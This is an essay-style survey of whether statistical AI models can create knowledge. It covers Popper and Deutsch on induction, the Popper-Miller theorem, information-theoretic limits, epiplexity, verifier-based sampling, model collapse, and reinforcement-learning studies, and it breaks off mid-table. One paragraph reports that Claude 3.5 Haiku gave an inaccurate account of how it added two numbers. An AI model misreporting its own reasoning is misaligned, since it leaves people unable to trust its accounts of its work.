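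DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Beisbart thinks its record justifies believing that its next prediction will be true, or at least an excellent approximation. Velthoven and Marcus reject instrumentalism, the view that knowledge needs no explanation as long as it works. A predicted shape doesn't explain why the protein folds that way, but a biologist can use it to explain something else, such as why a mutation stops an enzyme from working.

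**The language model's proof.** Scientific American's example is a proof of an Erdős problem that an amateur named Price got from a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro. heise online's *Creative solution* reports that the mathematician Jared Lichtman considered the raw output poor and that it took an expert to understand it. Lichtman and Terence Tao then shortened the proof to clarify its main insight. On the traditional account, perhaps nobody knew the result until an expert had worked through the text, but in Popper's sense the text already contained the knowledge. Lichtman and Tao seem to have clarified an insight that was in the output, which suggests that the model contributed at least part of the explanation as well as the proof.

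Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, regards human understanding as the real product of mathematics, and theorems and proofs as only the residue. This may be a good account of why people do mathematics. But if knowledge has to be human understanding, no machine could have it, however good its proofs were, and the question of whether language models can create knowledge would be settled by definition.

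### Quantum gravity as a test

In September 2025 Deutsch said what would change his mind about language models. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was in Berlin to collect an award from the publisher Axel Springer. TelecomLive's *'Would that be enough to convince you'* reports that Mathias Döpfner of Axel Springer asked Altman about his favourite book, which was *The Beginning of Infinity*, and then surprised him by bringing in Deutsch by live link from Oxford.

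Altman asked Deutsch to suppose that a future model, GPT-8, worked out quantum gravity, a theory that would reconcile quantum mechanics with Einstein's account of gravity. Altman also supposed that the model "could tell you its story of how it did it", including why it had decided to work on that problem, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*. Asked whether this would show that the model had general intelligence, Deutsch said, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

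Deutsch made a significant concession in Berlin when he agreed that a machine's work could be enough to convince him. He had told the Sana podcast that language models were very useful, but that artificial general intelligence (AGI) lay in almost the opposite direction. He had also said that the sign of AGI would be a theory of what general intelligence is, not anything in a machine.

However, Deutsch considers the story very important. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", not turning prompts into output. A model that solved quantum gravity because a researcher told it to would therefore meet only part of the test.

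The story is also the hardest part to judge, because a language model can write a convincing but inaccurate account of its own thinking. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) examines how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model wrote that it had carried the one, as children learn to do at school. But inside the network, one pathway estimated the rough sum while another worked out the last digit. People often misreport their own reasoning too, so this doesn't show that the model wasn't thinking. Still, physicists would probably learn more by checking whether the theory of quantum gravity itself fits experiments and is hard to vary.

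Windows Central objects that a model could solve quantum gravity and still be poor at other things. This is a good reason not to treat the feat as proof of general intelligence, but the model would still have created explanatory knowledge. SlashGear suggests that such a model might also be conscious, which doesn't follow from anything Altman or Deutsch said.

Deutsch doesn't seem to have said whether any of the AI results of 2026 come close to meeting the test.

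### Which sense each argument needs

*Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, an essay by a follower of Deutsch, claims that language models remix their training data and don't originate explanatory theories. A correct proof by a method found nowhere in the data is evidence against the first claim, but it is evidence against the second only if it also helps explain why the theorem is true.

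Some sceptics argue that learning from data is induction and so can't explain anything. This argument uses Deutsch's explanatory sense of knowledge, so its supporters can accept all of AlphaFold's correct predictions. Others argue that a model's output contains nothing that wasn't already in its data. That argument is about new results, so it should be judged by the practical sense of knowledge and Boden's historical standard of novelty. One correct result that nobody had found before is a counterexample, unless the sceptic can explain why results that follow from the data don't count as new.

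The argument about concepts also requires historical novelty, but the idea must be new, not just the answer. A model could prove a new theorem using only concepts mathematicians already had. A list of AI discoveries can directly show that machines create knowledge in the practical sense. Showing that they create explanations or concepts requires examining what each discovery contains and how much of it people supplied.

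## The argument that learning from data is induction and cannot explain

Deutsch and his followers deny that today's AI can create explanations, because of how the models learn. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Statistical models learn by induction, which means that they infer general patterns from observed cases.
2. Induction cannot produce explanations.
3. The progress that matters most depends on new explanations.
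4. So statistical models cannot create the knowledge that matters most.

The conclusion follows only if the models cannot produce explanations by any means other than induction. Few people deny that science needs explanations, so the dispute is about whether induction can produce them and whether the models do anything besides induction.

### From Hume to Deutsch

In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked why anyone should expect bread to nourish them tomorrow just because it did yesterday. The expectation doesn't follow logically, since tomorrow's bread could be poisonous without contradiction. Pointing out that the future has always resembled the past so far doesn't justify it either, because that argument assumes the past is a guide to the future. Philosophers call this the problem of induction.

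Hume grants that people always draw the inductive conclusion and asks only what justifies it, in a passage that Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) quote in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*. So his problem doesn't stop a person or a machine from making correct inductive predictions.

Popper agreed that induction has no justification, but thought that science doesn't need induction, because guessing and testing are enough. He also argued that people never learn by induction, because they can't observe anything without some prior idea of what to look for. Deutsch argues that induction couldn't produce explanations anyway, because they usually concern things that nobody has observed.

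Deutsch's followers apply this to AI. Habaraduwa (2024), in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*, points out that people have only ever seen the Sun keep rising, yet astronomers can predict that it will die in billions of years. They base this prediction on a theory of how stars work and could not have extrapolated it from past sunrises. Velthoven and Marcus compare a trained network to Bertrand Russell's chicken, which expects food whenever the farmer appears, until the day he comes to kill it. Velthoven and Marcus think AI can help scientists as a calculator does, but can't come up with new explanations.

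The chicken had only its own experience to learn from, while a language model is trained on text about farms, what happens to chickens there, and how stars work. That text includes explanations people have already written, so the model can at least learn those. It is an open question whether it can produce new ones.

Habaraduwa's other example is the asteroid Ceres. In 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi observed it 22 times before the Sun's glare hid it, and the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss worked out where it would reappear by fitting an orbit with six adjustable numbers. Habaraduwa contrasts Gauss's prediction with Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which he considers an explanation. But Gauss needed only 22 observations because Kepler had already worked out the shape of such orbits. A neural network has billions of adjustable numbers and starts with no such theory, which is one reason it needs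 so much more data.

### Evidence and probability

Many statisticians answer Hume with probability. They accept that evidence can't prove a theory but say that it can make the theory more probable, according to Bayes' rule:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

Here $P(h)$ is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence $e$, and $P(h \mid e)$ is its probability afterwards. If the hypothesis implies the evidence, $P(e \mid h)$ is 1 and the rule divides $P(h)$ by $P(e)$. The hypothesis then becomes more probable, unless its probability was 0 or the evidence was already certain.

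Popper objected that the rule never helps anyone choose between two hypotheses that both imply the evidence, because it divides both their probabilities by the same number. Martin and colleagues adapt an example of his. One hypothesis is that all swans are white. The other is that all swans are black except in Raleigh, North Carolina, where they are white. Researchers who look only in Raleigh could see a million white swans without changing the ratio of the two probabilities. Popper called this result "shattering". *Proof of the impossibility of probabilistic induction* (2021) goes further and concludes that human thought can't be a product of the probability calculus, since people do discover general laws.

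The mathematics is correct, but it is as much a problem for Popper as for Bayes. Both hypotheses survive every test in Raleigh, so refutation can't separate them either. A follower of Deutsch would reject the exception for Raleigh as easy to vary, since it could just as well be for Boston. A Bayesian would give it a low probability from the start, for much the same reason. Both rely on a preference that didn't come from looking at swans, and either could settle the matter by looking at one swan in Boston.

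### The Popper-Miller theorem

Popper and the philosopher David Miller later found an argument that doesn't depend on comparing two hypotheses. In *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability* (1983), they mention that Popper had been producing such proofs for more than fifty years, and that they both found this one "pretty".

Popper and Miller split a hypothesis $h$ into two statements, "$h$ or $e$" and "$h$ or not-$e$", where $e$ is the evidence. If both statements are true, $h$ must be true, because one of $e$ and not-$e$ must be false. The statement "$h$ or $e$" follows from the evidence by logic alone, so they treat "$h$ or not-$e$" as the part of the hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence. If evidence ever gives inductive support, it should make "$h$ or not-$e$" more probable.

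It never does, and the proof takes three steps:

1. After someone observes $e$, the statement "$h$ or not-$e$" can be true only if $h$ is true. Its new probability is $P(h \mid e)$.
2. Before the observation, the statement was false only in the case where $e$ is true and $h$ is false. Its old probability was therefore $1 - P(e)\,(1 - P(h \mid e))$.
3. Subtracting the old probability from the new one gives

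$$-\,(1 - P(h \mid e))\,(1 - P(e))$$

Neither bracket can be negative, so the change is never positive. It is zero only if the evidence was certain beforehand or makes the hypothesis certain.

Suppose someone rolls a fair die out of sight. The hypothesis is that it shows a six, and the evidence is that it shows an even number.

| Statement | Numbers that make it true | Probability before | Probability after | Change |
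|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six or even ($h$ or $e$) | 2, 4, 6 | 1/2 | 1 | +1/2 |
| Six or odd ($h$ or not-$e$) | 1, 3, 5, 6 | 2/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Six ($h$) | 6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | +1/6 |

The changes of +1/2 and −1/3 add up to the rise of 1/6, and the two changes add up to the total in the same way for any hypothesis and any evidence. Popper and Miller concluded that evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis only because the hypothesis partly repeats the evidence. They called this "completely devastating" to the idea that probability can measure inductive support.

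### Does the split isolate what goes beyond the evidence?

*On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability* (1988) records that I. J. Good, who proposed the intelligence explosion, was among the first critics. The critics mostly accept the algebra. Their main objection is that "$h$ or not-$e$" isn't the part of the hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence.

In the die example, the split leaves out the claim that the number is above three. This claim follows from the number being six but not from its being even, so it seems to go beyond the evidence. It doesn't follow from "six or odd" either, since the number could be one. It follows only from "even" and "six or odd" together. Yet learning that the number is even raises the probability that it is above three from 1/2 to 2/3. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* cites a 1994 verdict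 that philosophers had "almost uniformly rejected" Popper and Miller's account of what goes beyond the evidence, mainly because of examples like this.

Popper and Miller knew of such examples and thought they missed the point. "Above three" and "even" overlap, because each rules out one and three. Popper and Miller argued that probability never rises without such an overlap, so the rise is still deductive. They also challenged anyone who believes in induction to give a better definition of the part of a hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence.

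Popper and Miller are right that support always comes with some overlap, but this makes their standard for induction too strict. As *Deduction, Induction and Probabilistic Support* points out, two statements have no overlap only if the falsity of one guarantees the truth of the other. "The Sun rose today" and "the Sun will rise tomorrow" overlap, because both imply that the Sun rises on at least one of the two days. Inferring the second from the first is a familiar example of induction, but it wouldn't count as purely inductive by Popper and Miller's standard.

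The philosopher Donald Gillies defended the theorem in 1986 with a simpler argument. He reasoned that since "$h$ or $e$" follows from the evidence, any support for it must be deductive. Intellectual Mathematics gives Townsend's reply that even a hypothesis the evidence refutes would then receive deductive support. For example, if a die shows an even number, it can't show a three, yet the probability of "three or even" rises from 2/3 to 1.

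### What Deutsch takes from the theorem

Deutsch has spent years on a paper about the theorem with his colleague Matjaž Leonardis. In *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*, an episode of the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, he said the theorem's key point is that evidence can make a theory more probable while making most of the theory's consequences less probable. The exceptions are consequences that restate the evidence or come close to it.

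He illustrated this with Linda, a character from a well-known psychology experiment. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that of 100 women like Linda, 40 are feminists, 10 are bankers and 2 are both. Learning that Linda is a banker raises the probability that she is both a banker and a feminist from 2% to 20%. It also lowers the probability that she is a feminist from 40% to 20%, even though being both implies being a feminist.

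Carroll said he didn't find this convincing, since the same evidence also makes it more probable that Linda is a banker and not a feminist. With these numbers, that probability rises from 8% to 80%. Anyone who wants to know whether Linda is a feminist can calculate the probability directly and get the correct answer, 20%. The example is a good warning against assuming that evidence for a theory also supports everything the theory implies, but it isn't a problem for the probability calculus.

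Deutsch's better argument is that scientists don't look for the most probable theory. Ancient astronomers described a planet's path as a combination of circles moving on circles, called epicycles. An ellipse is one such combination, so the theory that a planet moves on some system of epicycles is more probable than Kepler's theory that it moves on an ellipse. Kepler's theory was still better, because it ruled out far more. Popper had already argued that science aims at high content and therefore not at high probability.

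This has little bearing on language models. The theorem concerns degrees of belief in hypotheses, while a language model assigns probabilities to tokens. Velthoven and Marcus write that much of current AI works by giving a statement more probability when an observation agrees with it, but pretraining only makes a network better at predicting text. The same network may continue one document with Kepler's theory and another with Ptolemy's. The theorem also doesn't restrict which hypotheses anyone can think of. If it showed that a machine can't come up with a theory after seeing data, it would show the same about people.

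### Felin and Holweg on powered flight

The management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Theory Is All You Need*. They argue that AI predicts from data about the past, while people form theories and then produce new data. They say that a model trained on everything written by 1633 would have described Galileo as deluded.

Felin and Holweg begin with how children learn to talk. A child hears about 20,000 words a day, or 36.5 million by the age of five. The language models of early 2024 had trained on about 13 trillion tokens, some 350,000 times as many. Felin and Holweg infer that children must be doing something other than absorbing statistics. The gap is good evidence that people learn language far more efficiently than models do, but weaker evidence about what a model can do once it has learned. A child also starts with a brain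 that evolution has shaped.

Their main example is the aeroplane. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that human flight was impossible because no bird heavier than about 50 pounds can fly, and even turkeys struggle to take off. Lord Kelvin and the astronomer Simon Newcomb also thought it was impossible. Otto Lilienthal died in a glider in 1896. In 1903, after Samuel Langley's machine failed in public, the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure.

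Felin and Holweg conclude that a rational Bayesian, who matches belief to evidence, should not have believed in powered flight and would have given up. In their view, new knowledge needs people whose beliefs go beyond the data, because such people know which experiments to try. The Wrights had a theory that they had to solve lift, propulsion and steering, so they knew which data mattered. LeConte had plenty of data on birds, but he could not have learned from it that weight was the wrong thing to look at.

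The point about relevance is strong, but the history is less one-sided than they make it. Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides before his death, so there was already good evidence that a heavier-than-air machine could carry a person. LeConte drew a bad inference from one kind of data and ignored the rest.

A Bayesian also doesn't have to expect a project to succeed to try it. If an attempt has a 2% chance of success and success would be worth a hundred times the cost, the expected return is twice the cost. Deutsch told Carroll that nobody can plan research this way, because the best result of an experiment is one that nobody foresaw. That is often true of basic science, but the Wrights knew they were trying to build a flying machine.

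Felin and Holweg admit that they picked a case where the stubborn believers turned out to be right. Many others held on to equally unpopular beliefs and were wrong. The Wrights differed in that their plane flew. If tests separate good ideas from bad ones, a machine that proposes and tests many unlikely designs could find the good ones too. Manning, Zhu and Horton, whom Felin and Holweg criticise, argued in 2024 that language models can already propose social science hypotheses and help test them.

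Some of Felin and Holweg's evidence about AI is now out of date. They wrote that language models only repeat reasoning they have read, and cited a set of puzzles by François Chollet as a test of whether a system can solve problems it hasn't seen before. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) that the model of that name scored 97.5% on the original version. Felin and Holweg did say in a footnote that future systems might reproduce the kind of reasoning they regard as human.

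### Whether training is induction

Some critical rationalists, followers of Popper, hold that induction is impossible, not just unjustified. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, a LessWrong post, states that people don't do induction "and neither will AI's". This is hard to reconcile with the premise that statistical models learn by induction. The models do learn, since they predict text they have never seen. If induction is impossible, they must learn in some other way, and an argument against induction doesn't apply to them.

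According to the post, the knowledge comes from the programmers, as with AlphaGo. Commenters replied with AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. The author answered that the programmers still knew that playing against oneself works for board games and not for poetry. That was real knowledge, but it was about how to learn, and nobody at DeepMind knew the moves that AlphaZero later found.

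In *Nothing New Under the Sun*, the philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch argues instead that language models show that induction works. The designers of a language model make assumptions about the network, such as how many layers it has, but almost none about language. Training then derives general patterns from examples almost mechanically, as inductivists since Francis Bacon have said science should. Pietsch notes that Gillies, who defended the Popper-Miller theorem, had concluded by 1996 that machine learning rehabilitates induction.

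Pietsch uses "induction" to mean what he calls variational induction, a relative of the eliminative induction of Bacon and John Stuart Mill. It works by changing the circumstances and seeing what makes a difference, rather than by counting white swans. Take the sentence "She put the kettle on because she wanted some", which probably continues with "tea". If "radio" replaces "kettle", the next word is more likely to be "music". If "he" replaces "she", little changes. With enough varied text, training can pick out which words matter to the continuation.

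Experimenters use the same logic when they change one thing at a time to find a cause. If Pietsch is right, the first premise of the argument is true but the second is doubtful, because finding causes is a large part of explaining. Deutsch could reply that what makes a difference in a text may make no difference in the world. A falling barometer makes the word "storm" more likely, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring rain. He could also reply that knowing a cause doesn't always explain its effect, since people knew that willow bark relieves pain long before anyone could say why. A model with laboratory tools could answer the first objection by running the experiment. The second is harder to answer, because varying the circumstances doesn't by itself suggest a mechanism that nobody has seen.

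### Training as conjecture and refutation

Training can also look like Popper's method of conjecture and criticism. A network's random starting parameters are in effect a very bad guess about how text continues, and each batch of text exposes errors in it. But the algorithm always moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the error, rather than blindly, and the only criticism is a single number. A scientist can reject a theory as arbitrary before testing it, or decide that the test was at fault, but pretraining has no step for either.

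Reinforcement learning with a verifier is closer to what Popper described, because the verifier tests whole answers and accepts or rejects them. Popper said that a conjecture can come from anywhere, so it shouldn't matter that the answer came from a network trained on old text.

The contrast between induction and selection is also less sharp than it sounds, because one equation covers both:

$$x_i' = \frac{x_i f_i}{\sum_j x_j f_j}$$

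In a simple model of natural selection, $x_i$ is a variety's share of the population and $f_i$ is its average number of offspring. In Bayes' rule, $x_i$ is the probability of a hypothesis and $f_i$ is the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the evidence. A refuted hypothesis has an $f_i$ of zero, so its probability falls to zero. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect on a model's answers. Suppose 1% of the answers use a method that works, and each round of training doubles the odds of that method. After ten rounds, 91% of the answers will use it.

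The equation has no term for new variants, so anything that starts with a share of zero stays at zero. Mutations supply the variants in nature and sampling supplies them in a language model, though a sceptic can say that sampling never produces a really new explanation. Deutsch thinks people have a special program for coming up with explanations, perhaps only "a few K of code" that apes lack, and he told Carroll that adding trillions of bits of data won't produce it. But he also says nobody has the slightest idea how it works, and if we don't know that, it is hard to be sure that training could never produce a network that does the same thing.

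## The argument that a model's output holds nothing its data did not

Another argument that statistical models can't create knowledge starts from a theorem of information theory, the mathematical study of messages that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. The argument doesn't depend on any view of induction, and it concludes that a model can only rearrange the data its developers gave it. People who call language models "stochastic parrots" usually mean something similar.

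### The data-processing inequality

Shannon measured information in bits, by how much uncertainty it removes. The mutual information $I(X;D)$ is the number of bits that learning $D$ gives you, on average, about $X$. Suppose $X$ is a fair coin toss you didn't see, so you have one bit of uncertainty. A report from a witness who is right 90% of the time gives you 0.53 bits. If you hear the report from a friend who repeats it correctly 90% of the time, what you hear is right 82% of the time and gives you 0.32 bits.

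Passing a message along can lose information but never add any. If $X$ influences $D$, $D$ influences $Z$, and $Z$ has no other connection to $X$, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D)$$

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) applies this result, the data-processing inequality, to AI. $X$ is whatever the model is meant to learn about, such as which answers to a kind of question are correct. $D$ is the training data, and $Z$ is the trained model. Training also uses random numbers, but they have no connection to $X$, so they can't add information about it. The same reasoning covers any text the model later writes.

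Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, obeys a similar rule:

$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c$$

Here $x$ is the data, $f$ is a procedure that transforms the data, and $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the data. The rule holds because one way to produce $f(x)$ is to run the shortest program for $x$ and then apply $f$. If $f$ is a few thousand lines of training and sampling code, the model's output can be only slightly more complex than the data.

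No AI system violates either rule. But the sceptic's conclusion also depends on two assumptions, that the system gets information only from its training data and that information in these technical senses includes everything a person could learn. The first is false of many AI systems, and the second is false in general.

### Factoring a number

Only one pair of primes multiplies to 8,051. In Shannon's sense, anyone who has the number already has all the information about its factors, because the number leaves no uncertainty about them. Kolmogorov complexity gives nearly the same result, since a short program can find the factors by trying every divisor. Yet most people would have to do some work to find that the factors are 83 and 97.

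Factoring larger numbers can take an enormous amount of work. In 2020 Fabrice Boudot and colleagues factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number that the company RSA had published as a challenge. The computation took the equivalent of about 2,700 years on one processor core. It added no Shannon information, but people learned the number's factors, which nobody had been able to work out before.

By this standard, mathematicians never add information either, because their theorems follow from axioms they already had. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* about AlphaZero, which taught itself chess. The rules of chess and the training algorithm are both short, so in the technical sense the trained network contains almost no information beyond them. But the network takes up megabytes and plays better than any person.

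Finzi and colleagues think the puzzle comes from assuming an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer would know the best move in every position of a game as soon as it knew the rules, while people and machines have to work it out.

### Epiplexity

To measure what a limited observer can learn, Finzi and colleagues propose a quantity called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". They consider every program $P$ that can assign probabilities to the possible data $X$ within a time limit $T$, and choose the one with the smallest total of

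$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

The first term is the program's length in bits. The second is the average number of bits that someone who already has the program needs to specify the data. It is small if the program gives the actual data a high probability. The length of the best program is the epiplexity, the amount of structure the observer can find in the data. The second term measures what still looks random to that observer.

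A million coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because the best program just gives heads and tails equal probability, but their time-bounded entropy is a million bits. A million alternating zeros and ones have very little of either.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method measures how far the network's penalty for bad predictions is above its final level at each point in training, then adds up these differences. The penalty never falls if the data are pure noise, and it falls quickly and then levels off if they are simple. A long, gradual fall means the network keeps learning structure.

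They tested this on three other eight-entry rules like Rule 110. They started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained networks to predict the last row from the first. The networks learned Rule 15 quickly, made no progress on Rule 30, and kept improving on Rule 54 as they got more computing power. Rule 54's epiplexity was high. The three programs are about equally short and ran for the same number of steps, but only Rule 54 produced a lot for a limited observer to learn.

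A network can also learn methods that the process behind its data never used. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. To predict the murderer's name near the end of a detective story, a model has to work it out from the clues, while the author may have chosen the murderer first and invented the clues afterwards. In a simpler experiment, Finzi and colleagues generated sequences from a table of probabilities and hid part of the table from the network. The network learned to estimate the missing probabilities from the sequence, which the program that generated it never had to do.

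These results contradict the claim that computation can't create anything to learn, but they don't show that the structure it creates is useful or new to people. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a network extracts, whether or not that structure is relevant to a task. Computation can't settle facts that the data leave open. For example, if the data don't determine whether a cliff in Greenland contains a certain fossil, someone has to examine the cliff to find out.

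### Transcendence

Without any new information, a model can also outperform everyone who produced its data. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained networks on games from the website Lichess to predict the next character in the record of a game. The training data included no boards or lists of rules. They trained one network only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500.

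The first two networks reached ratings of around 1,500, well above any player in their data, but only when the program sampled at a very low temperature, so that it nearly always chose the most probable move. This works like a majority vote. Suppose players in some position find the best move 40% of the time and make each of six bad moves 10% of the time. A network that imitates them exactly also finds the best move 40% of the time. If the program always takes the network's most probable move, it plays the best move every time.

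Most of the benefit came from a few positions, probably ones where weak players often blunder but in different ways. The third network didn't surpass 1,500. A vote can't remove a mistake that most voters share, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this network's data were too uniform. They did find less variety in the stronger players' moves.

Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. They are right, because voting can only select a move that many players already make. But the experiment refutes the idea that an imitator can never surpass the people it imitates. Together, the games contained the information needed for better play, though no single player had all of it.

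### Sampling with a verifier

Voting among a model's answers fails when the correct answer is rare. Suppose one in 10,000 of its answers to some problem is right. A set of 50,000 samples will contain five right answers on average, and has a 99.3% chance of containing at least one. A verifier can pick out the right answers, but a vote would choose the most common wrong answer.

Li and colleagues add a term to the data-processing inequality for an outside signal $S$, such as the verdicts of a verifier:

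$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;D) + I(X;S \mid D)$$

The new term is the information the signal gives about $X$ beyond what is in the data. Random sampling produces a variety of answers, but the information about which are right comes from the verdicts. In the example above, a pass carries about 13 bits ($\log_2 10{,}000$), and a fail carries almost none.

This describes a laboratory experiment well, since its result may not follow from anything in the data. It fits a proof checker less well, although Li and colleagues count proof checkers as outside signals too. If the data include the axioms and the rules of logic, they already determine which proofs are valid, so the checker adds no information in Shannon's sense. It is still useful because checking a proof usually takes far less computation than finding one, just as multiplying 83 by 97 is easier than factoring 8,051.

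In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeated sampling helps. An open model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts. A fix counted if it passed the software's own tests. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. On programming-contest problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

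Sampling works only if the chance of a right answer isn't too small. The Pythia models, an older family, solved none of the contest problems in 10,000 attempts. The verifier must also be reliable. In the software benchmark, the tests for 11.3% of the problems gave inconsistent results for the same code. In the programming contests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected at least one solution listed as correct.

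### When nothing can check the answer

Brown and colleagues also tried to pick out right answers without a verifier. They sampled answers to 128 competition mathematics problems from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and compared how often the right answer appeared among the samples with how often a selection method chose it. The methods were majority voting, a second model that scored the answers, and a combination of the two.

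| Samples per problem | Right answer appears at least once | Best selection method chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.9% | 40.50% |
| 10,000 | 98.44% | 41.41% |

With a hundred times as many samples, the model produced right answers to nearly all the remaining problems, but the selection methods barely improved. Some of the right answers may have been lucky guesses, since the researchers graded only the final answers. When they checked 105 of the model's solutions to easier problems by hand, over 90% used valid reasoning.

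Asking more models doesn't help much if they all rely on the same evidence. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) gives a formula for the information in $m$ reports that all draw on one imperfect source:

$$\frac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{\tau^2 m}{\nu^2 + m\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the initial uncertainty about the quantity, $\sigma^2$ is the error in the source and $\nu^2$ is the error each reporter adds. If all three are 1, one report gives 0.29 bits, and infinitely many reports from the same source give only 0.5 bits. A hundred reports from separate sources of the same quality would give about 2.8 bits.

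Many questions in history, philosophy and long-term policy have no quick and reliable check. A model may well produce the right answer to such a question, but people have to recognise it by their own judgement, which is slow and often wrong. Sampling many answers from a model therefore adds much less to knowledge in these fields than in mathematics or programming.

### Model collapse

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models generated. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as the decline in performance that occurs when successive generations of models train on more and more of this synthetic data.

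Rare things tend to disappear first. Suppose 1% of the sentences in a text use some rare word. If a model imitates the text perfectly and writes 100 sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them uses the word. A successor trained only on those sentences would not learn the word, and neither would later generations.

The data-processing inequality implies that a model trained only on its predecessor's output can't contain more information about the world, in Shannon's sense, than its predecessor did. Li and colleagues give an example from their own work. They trained a model to infer a user's requirements and judge whether answers met them, then trained it repeatedly on its own earlier judgements. It got stricter each time, until it rejected nearly everything, although the answers stayed the same.

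Developers can avoid collapse by keeping enough human-written data in the training data, or by using a verifier to filter the synthetic data. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which filtered synthetic data worked much better than unfiltered data, and sometimes better than the full set of human-written data. But *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows in a simple statistical model that whether retraining helps depends partly on how biased and how selective the verifier is.

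AlphaZero trained entirely on its own games and kept getting better. It had a perfect verifier, because the rules of chess determine who won each game.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reinforcement learning with a verifier makes language models much better at mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether it gives them new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more often.

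They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then for that problem

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is closer to a measure of what the model can do at all. To estimate pass@k, researchers draw $N$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random $k$ of the $N$ samples include at least one correct one, which is $1 - \binom{N-c}{k}/\binom{N}{k}$.

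Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original (base) models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at $k = 128$. Yue and colleagues concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already in the base models and that training had narrowed its range.

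A made-up example shows how training can have both effects. A base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%, but its average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

Even if Yue and colleagues are right, their result doesn't support the claim that a model only repeats its data. They compared a trained model with its base model, not with the text the base model learned from. A base model that solves an unfamiliar problem once in 128 attempts may still have produced a solution that isn't in that text.

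Whether a base model can already solve a problem also depends on how many attempts it is allowed. A language model gives every possible token some probability, so it could in principle produce any text, including a proof of any provable statement. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would succeed with astronomically many attempts. They reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. But if training raised a proof's probability from one in a trillion to one in ten, it would be odd to say that the model could prove the theorem before training.

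Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion later in 2025 with a method called prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL). They trained a small model for longer and on more kinds of task, and reported that it solved some problems that the base model never solved, no matter how many attempts the base model had.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) offers an explanation for Yue's result. During training, the model attempts each problem eight times. If even one attempt succeeds, the model probably solves the problem about one time in eight, so its pass@256 is already almost 100%. More training on that problem can hardly raise it, but makes the model's answers less varied, which can reduce its chances on other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two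 benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues then focused the algorithm on problems the model rarely or never solved. When all eight attempts fail, the algorithm can only make those wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for other answers. The table gives their results for one model with 7 billion parameters.

| Model | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
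|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.5% | 96.2% | 7.4% | 53.3% |
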